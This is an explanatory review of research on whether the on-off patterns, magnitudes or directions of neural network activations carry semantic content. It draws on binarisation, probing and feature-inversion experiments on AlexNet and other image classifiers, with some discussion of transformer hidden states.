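# Activation patterns, magnitudes and directions: what carries semantic content in deep networks

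## What a layer's activations consist of

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. In a network that labels photographs, the first list holds the colour values of the pixels and the last holds a score for each possible label. There is no agreed way to interpret the lists in between, but they must contain whatever the network has extracted about fur, wheels or faces. Researchers have looked for this content in three properties of a list: which numbers are non-zero, how large each number is, and the direction of the whole list when treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions.

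Experiments on what carries semantic content usually remove one of the three components (pattern, magnitude or direction) and measure what the network can still do. Their results are easy to misread because "magnitude" has at least three meanings in this literature and "content" has at least four.

### Units, activations and the ReLU

Each number in a layer's list comes from a unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the nonlinearity, to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. A layer of 4,096 units produces 4,096 activations, which form the layer's activation vector.

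The early experiments on image classifiers concern the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a nonlinearity that leaves a positive weighted sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: f(x) = max(0, x). A unit whose weighted sum is 2.4 outputs 2.4, while a unit whose sum is −0.1, −2.4 or −50 outputs 0. A ReLU unit's activation therefore shows whether the unit is on or off and, if it is on, how strongly.

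### AlexNet

Much of the early evidence comes from a single image classifier, AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). A variant won that year's ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

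AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The units in a convolutional layer share weights. A filter, a small block of weights, slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where the pattern it detects occurs. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every activation from the previous layer, and the activations are no longer arranged by position. The first two of these layers have 4,096 units each, and the third has 1,000 outputs, one per class.

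ReLUs follow every layer before the output, so no activation that the experiments examine is negative. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the ReLU because a smaller test network reached a given training error six times faster with it than with the older tanh function. The ReLU also sets many activations to zero. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) measured the share of non-zero activations in a copy of AlexNet whose layers they labelled conv-1 to conv-5, fc-6 and fc-7. The share fell from 87.5% in conv-1 to 27.7% in conv-5 and 16.1% in fc-6, then rose to 21.6% in fc-7. For an average image, about 660 of the 4,096 units in fc-6 are therefore non-zero.

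### The transformer's hidden state

Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. This vector is the hidden state, or residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the work of one layer as two additions:

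h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector, so the hidden state at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

A transformer's hidden state is a sum that no ReLU clips at zero. Its coordinates can be negative and are almost never exactly zero, so practically all of them would count as "on", and an on-off pattern would not distinguish one input from another. On-off patterns do occur inside the MLP block, which expands the hidden state into a much wider layer, applies a nonlinearity and projects the result back. The original transformer used a ReLU as that nonlinearity, but many later models, including Llama 3, use a smoother gated function whose outputs are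 seldom exactly zero. A finding about which units are on in AlexNet therefore has no direct counterpart in a transformer's hidden state, and the nearest substitute is the sign of each coordinate.

### What "magnitude" can mean

This example uses three activation vectors from an imaginary layer of three ReLU units. Length here means a vector's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared components, and direction is the vector divided by its length.

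| Vector | On-off pattern | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | on, on, off | 3.16 | (0.95, 0.32, 0) |
| (1, 3, 0) | on, on, off | 3.16 | (0.32, 0.95, 0) |
| (6, 2, 0) | on, on, off | 6.32 | (0.95, 0.32, 0) |

The activation vectors (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (6, 2, 0) all have the same units on. The first two also have the same length, but they point 53 degrees apart because direction depends on the relative sizes of the activations. The third vector is double the first, so its active units have larger magnitudes but its direction is the same.

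Binarisation is the usual way to separate the units' on-off pattern from their magnitudes. Agrawal and colleagues set every positive activation to 1 and left the zeros unchanged, which preserves the information about which filters fired and where in the image. Binarisation turns each vector in the table into (1, 1, 0), discarding its length and the part of its direction that depends on relative magnitudes. If performance on a task stays the same, the task required neither, but a drop in performance doesn't by itself show which of the two losses caused it.

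A vector with negative entries has a corresponding split between its sign pattern and its absolute values. For example, (3, −1, 2) has the same signs as (1, −4, 2) and the same absolute values as (3, 1, 2). In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) use this split to reduce each coordinate of the hidden state to one bit, its sign. They propose that signs hold the content while magnitudes hold only its strength.

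*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026), a second paper from the same year, contrasts magnitude with direction and uses "magnitude" to mean the length of the whole vector. Vardhan and Teja write the hidden state as its length times a unit vector, h = ‖h‖ · ĥ, and alter one factor at a time. The two papers' operations have little in common. Replacing (3, −1, 2) by its signs gives (1, −1, 1), which points in a somewhat different direction, while multiplying it by 2 changes neither the signs nor the direction. The absolute values of single coordinates could therefore matter a good deal even if the length hardly matters.

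The last split concerns features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "dog ear" or "past tense". Many researchers no longer expect a feature to match a single unit. They use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, each with its own strength. If two of the learned directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), then (3, 1, 0) is the first at strength 1 plus the second at strength 2. Lowering the second strength to 1 gives (2, 1, 0), which points in a different direction although the same features and units are on. Lowering it to 0 gives (1, 1, 0), which turns the second feature off but leaves the same units on.

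Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) observed that many learned features make sense to people only at high strengths, so in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* they built a version of sparse coding in which every feature's strength is 0 or 1. Two values can be too few, however. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a node in a bracket-counting model that takes three distinct values, for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

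### What counts as carrying content

The most common test is whether a small second model, called a probe, can predict a property from the activations. The experimenter freezes the network, collects its activations on examples labelled for that property and trains the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. High accuracy shows that the property is recoverable from the activations, provided the probe has not memorised its examples. To check for memorisation, some experimenters train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

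A more demanding test measures how much of the input one can rebuild from a layer's activations. In feature inversion, the experimenter either searches for an image whose activations match the recorded ones or trains a second network to map activations back to images.

People can also look at the inputs that activate a unit or feature and try to say what these have in common. This is hard to do well. Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that a filter whose ten strongest images all show cats may still not respond to most cats, so a real "cat" filter must respond to nearly all cats and to little else.

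The fourth test changes the activations and watches the output. To remove a property, one can take the direction w that a linear probe has found and subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers can replace part of a layer's activations with the corresponding part from another input, or add a multiple of some direction to them, and see whether the output changes as expected.

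These tests disagree for several reasons, and the most obvious is that they require different amounts of information. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. The on-off pattern of 4,096 units could hold up to 4,096 bits, and AlexNet's input consists of 150,528 numbers. A degraded vector can therefore keep all the information needed to pick the label but lack most of what is needed to produce a recognisable picture.

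An object class can be readable from a layer's activations even when no single filter detects it. Agrawal and colleagues looked for filters in conv-5 that detect one object class by themselves and found them for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, a linear classifier needed about 30 to 40 of the 256 filters to reach 90% of its full performance. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. Trying to name what each unit detects would miss these concepts, however important they were.

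The most consequential gap is between the information present in a layer's activations and the information the network uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this directly by training sentence encoders, of a kind that predates transformers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version on ordinary sentence pairs and another on an equally large set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense, which would score 50% by chance, scored 82.9% on the first version of one encoder and 82.8% on the second. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When the same type of encoder started with random word vectors and trained on the full set of ordinary pairs, the probe scored only 61.4%. That is still above chance,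 and in further experiments the encoders retained properties that were pure noise with respect to their task.

Training does not force a network to erase information it does not need. Each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state, so information from early layers can persist whether or not a later layer uses it. That information may also serve a purpose other than producing the current output. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study features that appear redundant for predicting the next token and estimate how far the features' influence on later tokens explains why they arise.

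Researchers therefore disagree about how much a successful probe proves. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, requires a representation to carry information that the system can exploit, and it treats probing as a simple test of both conditions. This view has some merit for linear probes, since the next layer also begins with weighted sums and could extract what the probe extracts. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes the concern that more complex probes may infer features that the network never uses. But a network may be able to exploit information without doing so, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction between availability and causal use well established.

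Interventions give more direct evidence of what a network uses, but they can also mislead. If removing a property leaves the output unchanged, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. If adding a direction changes the output, it may do so through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Reading a concept and intervening on it can also involve different coordinates. In four language models, Nalagatla and colleagues found almost no relation between the coordinates whose signs reveal a concept and those that make the model produce it, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11.

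The relative importance of direction and length also depends on which output is measured. Vardhan and Teja changed either the direction or the length of hidden states in small Pythia models, moving the states an equal distance in each case. Changing direction harmed next-token prediction more than changing length did, but it harmed subject-verb agreement less. The pattern differed in other architectures.

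## Classifying images from binarised activations

The most direct test of whether an image classifier's magnitudes matter is to remove them and classify again. Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2014, when researchers had just begun to reuse AlexNet's activations as ready-made descriptions of images. They called magnitude "largely unimportant". Their results support this well for AlexNet's last layers but less well for its convolutional layers.

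### AlexNet without its magnitudes

Agrawal and colleagues ran photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a different dataset from ImageNet, through their trained AlexNet. They binarised the activations of one layer at a time and trained a linear classifier on the result. In conv-5, for example, 256 filters each respond at 36 positions, so the classifier received 9,216 ones and zeros per photograph.

PASCAL VOC 2007 has about 5,000 training and 5,000 test photographs, labelled for 20 classes of object, such as sheep, sofas and buses. The score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the classifier ranks the test photographs by how likely they are to show it, and average precision is high when the photographs that do show it come near the top. The mAP is the mean over the 20 classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

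For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also kept the magnitudes but disrupted the information about position in two ways. Shuffling moves the responses at each position to a random new position, differently for each photograph. Max pooling keeps only each filter's largest response anywhere in the photograph. Neither method applies to fc-6 and fc-7, which have no spatial positions.

| Layer | Unchanged | Binarised | Positions shuffled | Max pooled |
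|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| conv-2 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| conv-3 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| conv-4 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| conv-5 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| fc-6 | 71.7 | 71.5 | – | – |
| fc-7 | 74.1 | 73.7 | – | – |

Binarisation lowered the score by 0.2 points in fc-6 and 0.4 in fc-7, about the size of the reported error bars, so for this task the on-off pattern of those layers was practically as good as the full activations. The score fell by 4.8 points in conv-5 and by 7.4 in conv-1, almost a third of conv-1's score, although Agrawal and colleagues described the drop as negligible in general. Nearly nine in ten conv-1 activations are non-zero for an average image, so their on-off pattern cannot vary much between images.

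Shuffling lowered the score more than binarisation did in every convolutional layer. But shuffling adds noise as well as removing information, because the classifier has a separate weight for every position and shuffling keeps sending responses to the wrong ones. The larger drop therefore doesn't establish that position matters more than magnitude. Max pooling also discards position, without adding this noise. It did much less harm than shuffling, and in conv-3 and conv-4 it raised the score. Neither the exact magnitudes nor the exact positions in the upper convolutional layers contributed much to naming the objects in a photograph.

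Object detection, in which the system must also draw a box around each object, separates the effects of binarisation and max pooling more clearly. Using conv-5, Agrawal and colleagues measured a detection mAP of 47.6 with the activations unchanged, 45.7 after binarisation and 25.4 after max pooling. Binarised activations still record where each filter fired, and this information was enough to preserve most of the detector's performance.

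The class information in conv-5 is also spread over many filters, which helps to explain why single magnitudes are dispensable. Agrawal and colleagues arrived at their typical figure of 30 to 40 filters per class by ranking the filters by the size of their weights in a linear classifier and retraining it on only the top few. The number needed for 90% of full performance ranged from 15 for people to 100 for cows and sofas. They also compared the 50 most useful filters for each class and found little overlap between classes, though related classes shared more. In this distributed code, a class corresponds to a combination of filters, most of which carry little information on their own. One binary filter can only divide photographs into two groups, but 30 of them have about a billion possible combinations of values. However, Agrawal and colleagues counted filters using real-valued, max-pooled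 responses, so the same 30 or 40 filters might not suffice after binarisation.

### Keeping only the strongest units

An average image activates several hundred units in fc-6. In *Mid-level Deep Pattern Mining*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2014) tested how many of these are needed to classify images. They cut photographs from MIT Indoor, a dataset covering 67 kinds of indoor scene, into overlapping patches of 128 by 128 pixels. For each patch, they computed the 4,096 fc-6 activations and set all but the k largest to zero. They left those k values unchanged in one version and set them to 1 in the other. They then took each unit's largest value across all the patches in a photograph and trained a linear classifier on the resulting vectors.

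| Units kept per patch (k) | Accuracy with values kept | Accuracy with values set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.10% | 54.34% |
| 20 | 56.33% | 59.15% |
| 50 | 60.34% | 61.35% |
| 100 | 61.68% | 61.29% |

Accuracy was 65.15% with all activations and their values, six points higher than with only the identity of the 20 strongest units in each patch. When 50 or fewer units were kept per patch, classifiers did better without the values than with them. Li and colleagues concluded that most of the information that distinguishes scenes lies in which units are strongest.

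Magnitude still determines which units are set to one. At k = 20, the unit with the 21st-largest activation is on, but it is set to zero, just like a unit that is off. The result therefore shows that the exact values of the strongest units add little once those units are known, but not that the full on-off pattern would work as well. Because the patches are combined, the vector for a whole photograph can also contain many more than k ones.

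Li and colleagues then treated the 20 indices for each patch like items in a shopping basket and applied an algorithm that retailers use to find products that customers often buy together. They used it to search for sets of indices that were common in patches from one class and rare elsewhere. Patches with the same set of indices looked alike and showed the same kind of thing, such as parts of aeroplanes, cows or motorbikes. An extended version of the work, *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2015), used these sets as a vocabulary for describing whole images.

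### On-off patterns as codes for finding similar images

A linear classifier can pick out a few informative units and ignore thousands of others. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2015) instead used k nearest neighbours, which has no weights to adjust. They recorded which units were active in a network's second-to-last layer as a string of bits, called a submask. To classify a new image, they found the training images with the most similar submasks and chose the most common label among them. This works only if images of the same class already activate similar sets of units.

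On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a ReLU network misclassified 161 of the 10,000 test images using its own output layer, while nearest neighbours misclassified 158 using the submasks. The submasks showed no visible grouping by digit before training but formed ten distinct clusters afterwards. Some of the images that the network misclassified lay in the cluster for the wrong digit.

For harder collections, Srivastava and colleagues used maxout networks, in which only the largest value in each small group of units passes to the next layer. They tested these on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. A submask here records which unit had the largest value in each group, so it differs slightly from a ReLU on-off pattern. With nearest neighbours, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.63% using the activations and 11.36% using the submasks. On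 CIFAR-100, it rose from 37.54% to 43.63%. Srivastava and colleagues reported smaller losses, of 1.25 and 2.26 points, but these compare the submasks with the values before the maximum was taken, which did worse than the activations. Discarding the values increased the error more when there were more classes.

The losses were larger still on ImageNet. A network similar to AlexNet had a top-five error of 19.2%, while nearest neighbours on its submasks had 29.2%. For a better network, the figures were 13.5% and 20.4%. Srivastava and colleagues expected submasks to match activations eventually, as networks improved. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the lost magnitudes, because the comparison also replaces a trained output layer with nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-100, making that change with the activations intact raised the error by three percentage points.

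The submasks still retrieved similar images nearly as well as codes from a method designed for the purpose. Their mean average precision over the first ten results was 56.7, compared with 59.3 for the specialised codes. The submasks for the whole ImageNet training set fitted into about half a gigabyte.

### Putting the pattern back into the network

The tests so far passed the binarised activations to a new classifier or a search. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (posted in 2024, with experiments from 2020) instead replaced one layer's activations in a trained network with its on-off pattern and let the remaining layers compute the label, with no retraining. They multiplied the ones and zeros by a constant for each layer to avoid a sudden change in scale. For example, if the constant is the average of the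 active units, (3, 1, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0).

Accuracy depended strongly on the depth of the replaced layer. In a small network with five convolutional layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when Jung and colleagues replaced a middle layer but stayed close to the original when they replaced the last one. On MNIST, the same design did well when either the first or the last layer was replaced. In VGG16, a much deeper ImageNet classifier, accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer but again held up well for the last. In the two small networks, accuracy was lowest where the largest share of units was on. This is consistent with the poor result for AlexNet's first layer, where many units were also on.

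Replacing activations in place tests whether the trained network can still classify images from their on-off patterns, while retraining a classifier tests whether those patterns contain enough information to separate the classes. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the vector (3, 1, 0) and one of a dog produces (0, 1, 3). The trained network labels an image "cat" if the first activation minus twice the second is positive. It classifies both photographs correctly, with scores of 1 for the cat and −2 for the dog. After replacement, the cat's vector is (2, 2, 0) and its score is −2, so the network labels it "dog". The two on-off patterns still differ, and a retrained classifier could separate them using the first unit alone. But if the dog's vector were (1, 3, 0), both photographs would have the same pattern, and a classifier retrained on the patterns could not separate them.

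Retraining therefore measures how much of the class information a linear classifier can recover from the pattern, whereas replacement tests whether the network's existing weights, which were trained with real magnitudes, still work without them. Low accuracy after replacement may mean only that the weights were trained with different values, which is why Jung and colleagues treated their accuracies as a lower bound on the information in the pattern. A change in a middle layer also passes through several more nonlinear layers, where errors can grow, than a change in the last layer does. Some of the recovery in the last layer may come from this difference rather than from a richer pattern.

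In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) binarised the activations of the last layer before the output in three ordinary ReLU networks, then measured accuracy first with the original output layer and then with a retrained one.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Binarised, original output layer | Binarised, retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.11% | 95.38% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.40% | 38.04% | 62.39% |
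| ImageNet | 56.66% | 53.67% | 54.06% |

On CIFAR-10, binarising the activations lowered accuracy by 37 points, and retraining the classifier recovered 24 of them. Testing only the original classifier would therefore have greatly understated how much information the pattern carries. A linear classifier on the pattern could not recover the other 13 points, so discarding magnitudes can reduce accuracy even at the last layer.

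On ImageNet, binarising layer fc-7 of AlexNet caused a much smaller loss of 3.0 points, but retraining recovered only 0.4 of them. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information rather than a mismatch with the old weights. Agrawal and colleagues had lost 0.4 points at the same layer on the 20 PASCAL classes. The two scores are not directly comparable, but 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, would plausibly need finer distinctions than 20.

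AlexNet tolerates binarisation in one layer, but its accuracy fell sharply when Wu and colleagues binarised every layer at once. It fell to 18.15% on CIFAR-10, and from 55.10% to 0.1% on ImageNet, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Each layer now computed its pattern from an input that earlier layers had already distorted. When they instead binarised the CIFAR-10 network one layer at a time, retraining the layers above after each step, accuracy reached 45.48%.

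If patterns do contain the information, the magnitudes might be recoverable from them. Jung and colleagues tried a simple method: for each unit, they counted the paths from the input that pass only through active units, assuming that a unit with more active paths has a larger value. These counts preserved accuracy better than the on-off pattern on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10 or in VGG16, where they had almost no correlation with the units' values before the ReLU.

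### Networks trained to give binary activations

The collapse of the fully binarised networks could mean that on-off patterns are too poor a code for image classification, or only that ordinary training does not prepare a network for them. To find out, Wu and colleagues built networks whose activations become binary during training. They replaced the ReLU with an adjustable bounded rectifier:

f(y) = min(max(ky + 0.5, 0), 1)

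Here y is the unit's weighted sum and k is a learned slope. The function is a gentle ramp between 0 and 1 when k is small, so training can proceed much as it does with a ReLU, and it becomes almost a step when k is large. Wu and colleagues added −log|k| to the training loss, which rewards steeper slopes and gradually pushes activations towards 0 or 1. After training, they replaced the function with a true step.

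With only the last layer binary, accuracy was 75.76% on CIFAR-10 and 56.13% on ImageNet, practically the same as with real values. With all layers binary, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.08% after retraining the output layer, 2.3 points below the ordinary network. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 55.10% to 43.33%. Doubling the number of channels in every layer raised ImageNet accuracy to 49.85%, so more binary units could make up for part of the lost precision.

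These networks show that on-off patterns can support classification when training puts the information in them. They are weak evidence about what ReLU networks do, because their binary codes are quite different from ReLU activation patterns. In Wu and colleagues' binary layer, 42% of the activations were ones, whereas only about a fifth of AlexNet's fc-7 activations are non-zero. *Learning Effective Binary Visual Representations with Deep Networks* (2018) makes the stronger claim that trained binary codes can equal or exceed real-valued ones in large-scale image recognition and object detection, but this is also weak evidence about ReLU networks.

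Binarising the activations also made individual units easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues computed how often images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes switched on each unit in the binary version of fc-7. Some units were on for every image in certain classes and off for every image in certain others, so for these units being off was as informative as being on. One such unit separated animals from man-made objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles.

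Other units had no obvious connection with the class labels. To interpret them, Wu and colleagues removed pieces of an image until the unit changed state, then looked at what remained. One unit responded to wing-like shapes, in butterflies and geese but also in mushrooms, sailboats and mountains. Others represented simpler properties, such as texture, so a clear on-off state does not guarantee that a unit represents a concept people would have chosen.

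Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, discouraged variation in magnitude without removing it. They treated each unit as a detector for a pattern. Whether the pattern is present should carry most of the unit's information about the class, while the unit's exact value reflects only how closely the input resembles the pattern. Their training method estimates whether the pattern is present and penalises variation in the unit's value within each state, present or absent, so the values should cluster around a different level for each.

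On CIFAR-10, suppressing variation in magnitude raised accuracy from 83.25% to 85.96% in a small network resembling AlexNet, and from 64.68% to 70.45% in a fully connected one. The gain does not prove that the variation was noise, because other methods that stop a network memorising its training data also help. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, raised the AlexNet-like network's accuracy to 85.95%.

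### Bit vectors in more recent work

More recent studies mostly use binarised activations to analyse networks, and few measure classification accuracy. For instance, *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (2024) estimates the dimension of image representations in ResNet18, a ReLU network with shortcuts between layers, by reducing each activation to zero or non-zero.

Binarised activations can also be used to make heat maps that show which parts of an image led to a label. A class activation map is a weighted sum of a convolutional layer's responses at each position, with larger weights for filters that matter more to the label. Jung and colleagues replaced the responses with ones and zeros and compared the resulting maps with ordinary ones. They tiled four photographs into one image, computed the map for one photograph's class, and checked whether it pointed to the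 right tile. The binarised maps were right in 97.2% to 97.7% of cases across VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, compared with 95.9% to 97.0% for the ordinary maps. The ordinary maps did better on a second test, which removes pixels in order of the importance each map assigns them and tracks how the network's accuracy changes. Magnitudes thus seem to help rank pixels by importance, but not to help find the right object.

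Jamil's doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* (2025), takes this approach further. It calls the on-off patterns of ReLU layers bit vectors, as *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had. Jamil argues that magnitudes mix up whether a unit fires with how strongly it fires, and that rescaling the layer changes them. Bit vectors avoid both problems and take up a sixtieth of the storage.

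The thesis is under embargo until January 2028, but its public abstract reports that Quant-CAM, a heat-map method built on bit vectors, is competitive with established gradient-based methods. On ResNet-50 it also beats Score-CAM, which works by altering the input, by 8% on a test that deletes important pixels and by 2% on one that inserts them. Quant-CAM runs in minutes, compared with hours for Score-CAM. Jamil also used bit vectors to rank the importance of channels and to compare networks trained with and without labels.

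These results support the view that on-off patterns keep much of what people need to explain a classifier's decisions. They do not update the accuracy figures from AlexNet, because the abstract gives no classification accuracy, and knowing roughly where the relevant filters fired can be enough to produce a good heat map. According to the abstract, Quant-CAM extends to transformers, but in a transformer without ReLUs, whether an activation counts as on depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

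## Reconstructing images from binarised activations

Feature inversion is a harder test of binarised activations than classification. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) found that binarising AlexNet's activations hardly changed the images they could reconstruct from fc-6. They concluded that the on-off pattern of fc-6 holds virtually all of the layer's information about the image. The scope of that conclusion depends on how they made and judged the reconstructions.

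### Two ways to invert a layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated inversion as a search. They recorded the activation vector Φ₀ that a photograph caused in one layer. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to make this quantity small:

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R(x)

Here Φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for the image x, so the first term measures how far the new image's activations are from the recorded ones. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which make an image look unnatural. When the penalty is too weak, the search produces images that match the activations very closely but barely resemble photographs.

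Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers were faithful to the originals but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were collages of similar parts, and in reconstructions from fc-7 and fc-8 a flamingo appeared several times at different positions and sizes. Repeated searches for an image matching the same activations also produced different images. A deep layer's activations therefore specify a set of images that all produce nearly the same activations in that layer.

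Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoder networks to turn AlexNet's activation vectors back into images, with a separate decoder for each layer. They trained the decoders on ImageNet photographs and left AlexNet unchanged. The loss was the squared error, which sums the squared differences between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the original.

This loss determines what the decoder tries to produce. For an activation vector φ, let m = E[x | φ] be the average of all natural images x that could have caused φ, weighted by how likely each one is. If the decoder outputs an image c, its expected error is:

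E[‖x − c‖² | φ] = E[‖x − m‖² | φ] + ‖m − c‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on c, so the error is lowest when c = m. Dosovitskiy and Brox call m the expected pre-image.

The reconstructions are blurred because the decoder averages over the possible originals. If a pixel is black (0) in half of them and white (1) in the other half, the best output is grey (0.5), even though none of them has a grey pixel there. Similarly, an object comes out with smeared edges if the activations don't determine its exact position. A sharp region therefore shows that the activations determine what is there, but a region can be blurred either because they don't or because the decoder failed to extract the information.

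The decoders' images from the convolutional layers looked much like the originals. The error roughly doubled from conv-5 to fc-6, but even the images from fc-7 and fc-8 kept the colours and rough positions of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from these layers were sharper but had lost both properties. One likely reason is that their search can return any natural-looking image whose activations match well enough, so it can miss a property that changes the activations only slightly. A decoder trained on more than a million photographs can learn to use these slight changes. A layer may therefore contain a property that one method fails to recover.

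### Binarisation and dropout

Dosovitskiy and Brox then altered AlexNet's activation vectors and passed them to decoders trained on unaltered ones. If the reconstructed image stayed the same, the decoder did not rely on the information the alteration had removed.

To binarise a vector with k active units and length L, they set every active unit to L/√k, which keeps the length unchanged. In fc-8, where activations can be negative, they also kept the signs. For dropout, they set a random half of the entries to zero and scaled up the rest to restore the length. They also combined the two, removing either a random half or the weakest half of the active units before binarising.

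The table applies these operations to an example vector of length 14. The last column describes in words the effect on reconstructions from fc-6 and fc-7, because Dosovitskiy and Brox plotted the errors but did not list their numerical values.

| Operation | Example | Loss of quality in fc-6 and fc-7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (11, 7, 5, 1, 0, 0) | – |
| Binarise | (7, 7, 7, 7, 0, 0) | Very small, especially in fc-6 |
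| Drop a random half | (0, 13.9, 0, 2.0, 0, 0) | Larger than for binarising |
| Drop a random half, then binarise | (0, 9.9, 0, 9.9, 0, 0) | Substantial |
| Drop the weakest half, then binarise | (9.9, 9.9, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Small |

Dropout harmed reconstructions more than binarisation did, even in fc-6 and fc-7, the two layers where AlexNet's own training uses dropout. Unlike binarisation, dropout keeps the relative magnitudes of the surviving units, but it switches off about half of the active ones. This suggests that the decoder relies more on which units are active than on their magnitudes. However, Dosovitskiy and Brox did not match the sizes of the two perturbations, and dropout may do more harm only because it moves the vector further.

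The two combined operations make a fairer comparison because they differ only in which units they keep. Both leave on about 330 of the roughly 660 active units in fc-6, all with the same value. Keeping the strongest 330 made the reconstruction only slightly worse, while keeping a random 330 made it much worse. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggested that the exact values hardly affect the reconstruction but indicate how important each unit is. If so, magnitude still matters as a ranking, as it did when Li and colleagues classified scenes using only the strongest units in each patch.

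In most layers, dropping the weakest half before binarising gave better images than binarising alone. This may be because binarising changes weak activations more than dropping them does. In the example vector, binarising raises the weakest active unit from 1 to 7, while dropping it lowers it from 1 to 0.

None of the decoders was trained on binarised vectors, so a poor reconstruction need not mean that information is missing. The same caveat applies to Jung and colleagues' replacement test. The success in fc-6 is more convincing because the decoder was not adjusted for binarised input, and the larger losses in the convolutional layers are an upper limit on what binarisation destroys there.

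### The role of training

To find out whether any network with AlexNet's architecture would store images in its on-off pattern, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders that combined this architecture with a decoder. This time they trained both parts, solely to reproduce the image. The autoencoders reconstructed images from the higher layers far better than in the original experiment, and almost perfectly from conv-5. Most of the original blur therefore came from information that AlexNet's training had discarded, not from a weak decoder.

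The autoencoders were also very sensitive to binarisation and dropout, so robustness to binarisation is not a general property of ReLU layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox attributed it to training with a classification objective and dropout. Dropout plausibly contributes because any unit may be missing at the next training step, so the network cannot rely on one unit's exact value and has to spread information over many units. An autoencoder without this constraint can store fine detail in exact values.

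The control does not show which of the two ingredients is responsible, because the classifier differed from the autoencoders in both. Some of the autoencoders' sensitivity may also reflect only the loss of detail that their intact reconstructions contained and AlexNet's never did.

### Colour in the class scores

AlexNet's last layer, fc-8, outputs 1,000 class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple and reconstructed all three images from their fc-8 scores. The reconstructions had the right colours, although none of the 1,000 scores is a colour value.

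Dosovitskiy and Brox next reconstructed each image from only its five largest scores, with the other 995 set to zero, and then from the 995 with the top five set to zero. The quality depended mainly on the 995 smaller scores. They linked this to "dark knowledge", the idea that the small probabilities a network gives to the classes it rejects carry more information than its prediction. For example, a red apple and a green one may both get the label "apple" but differ in how much they resemble other things.

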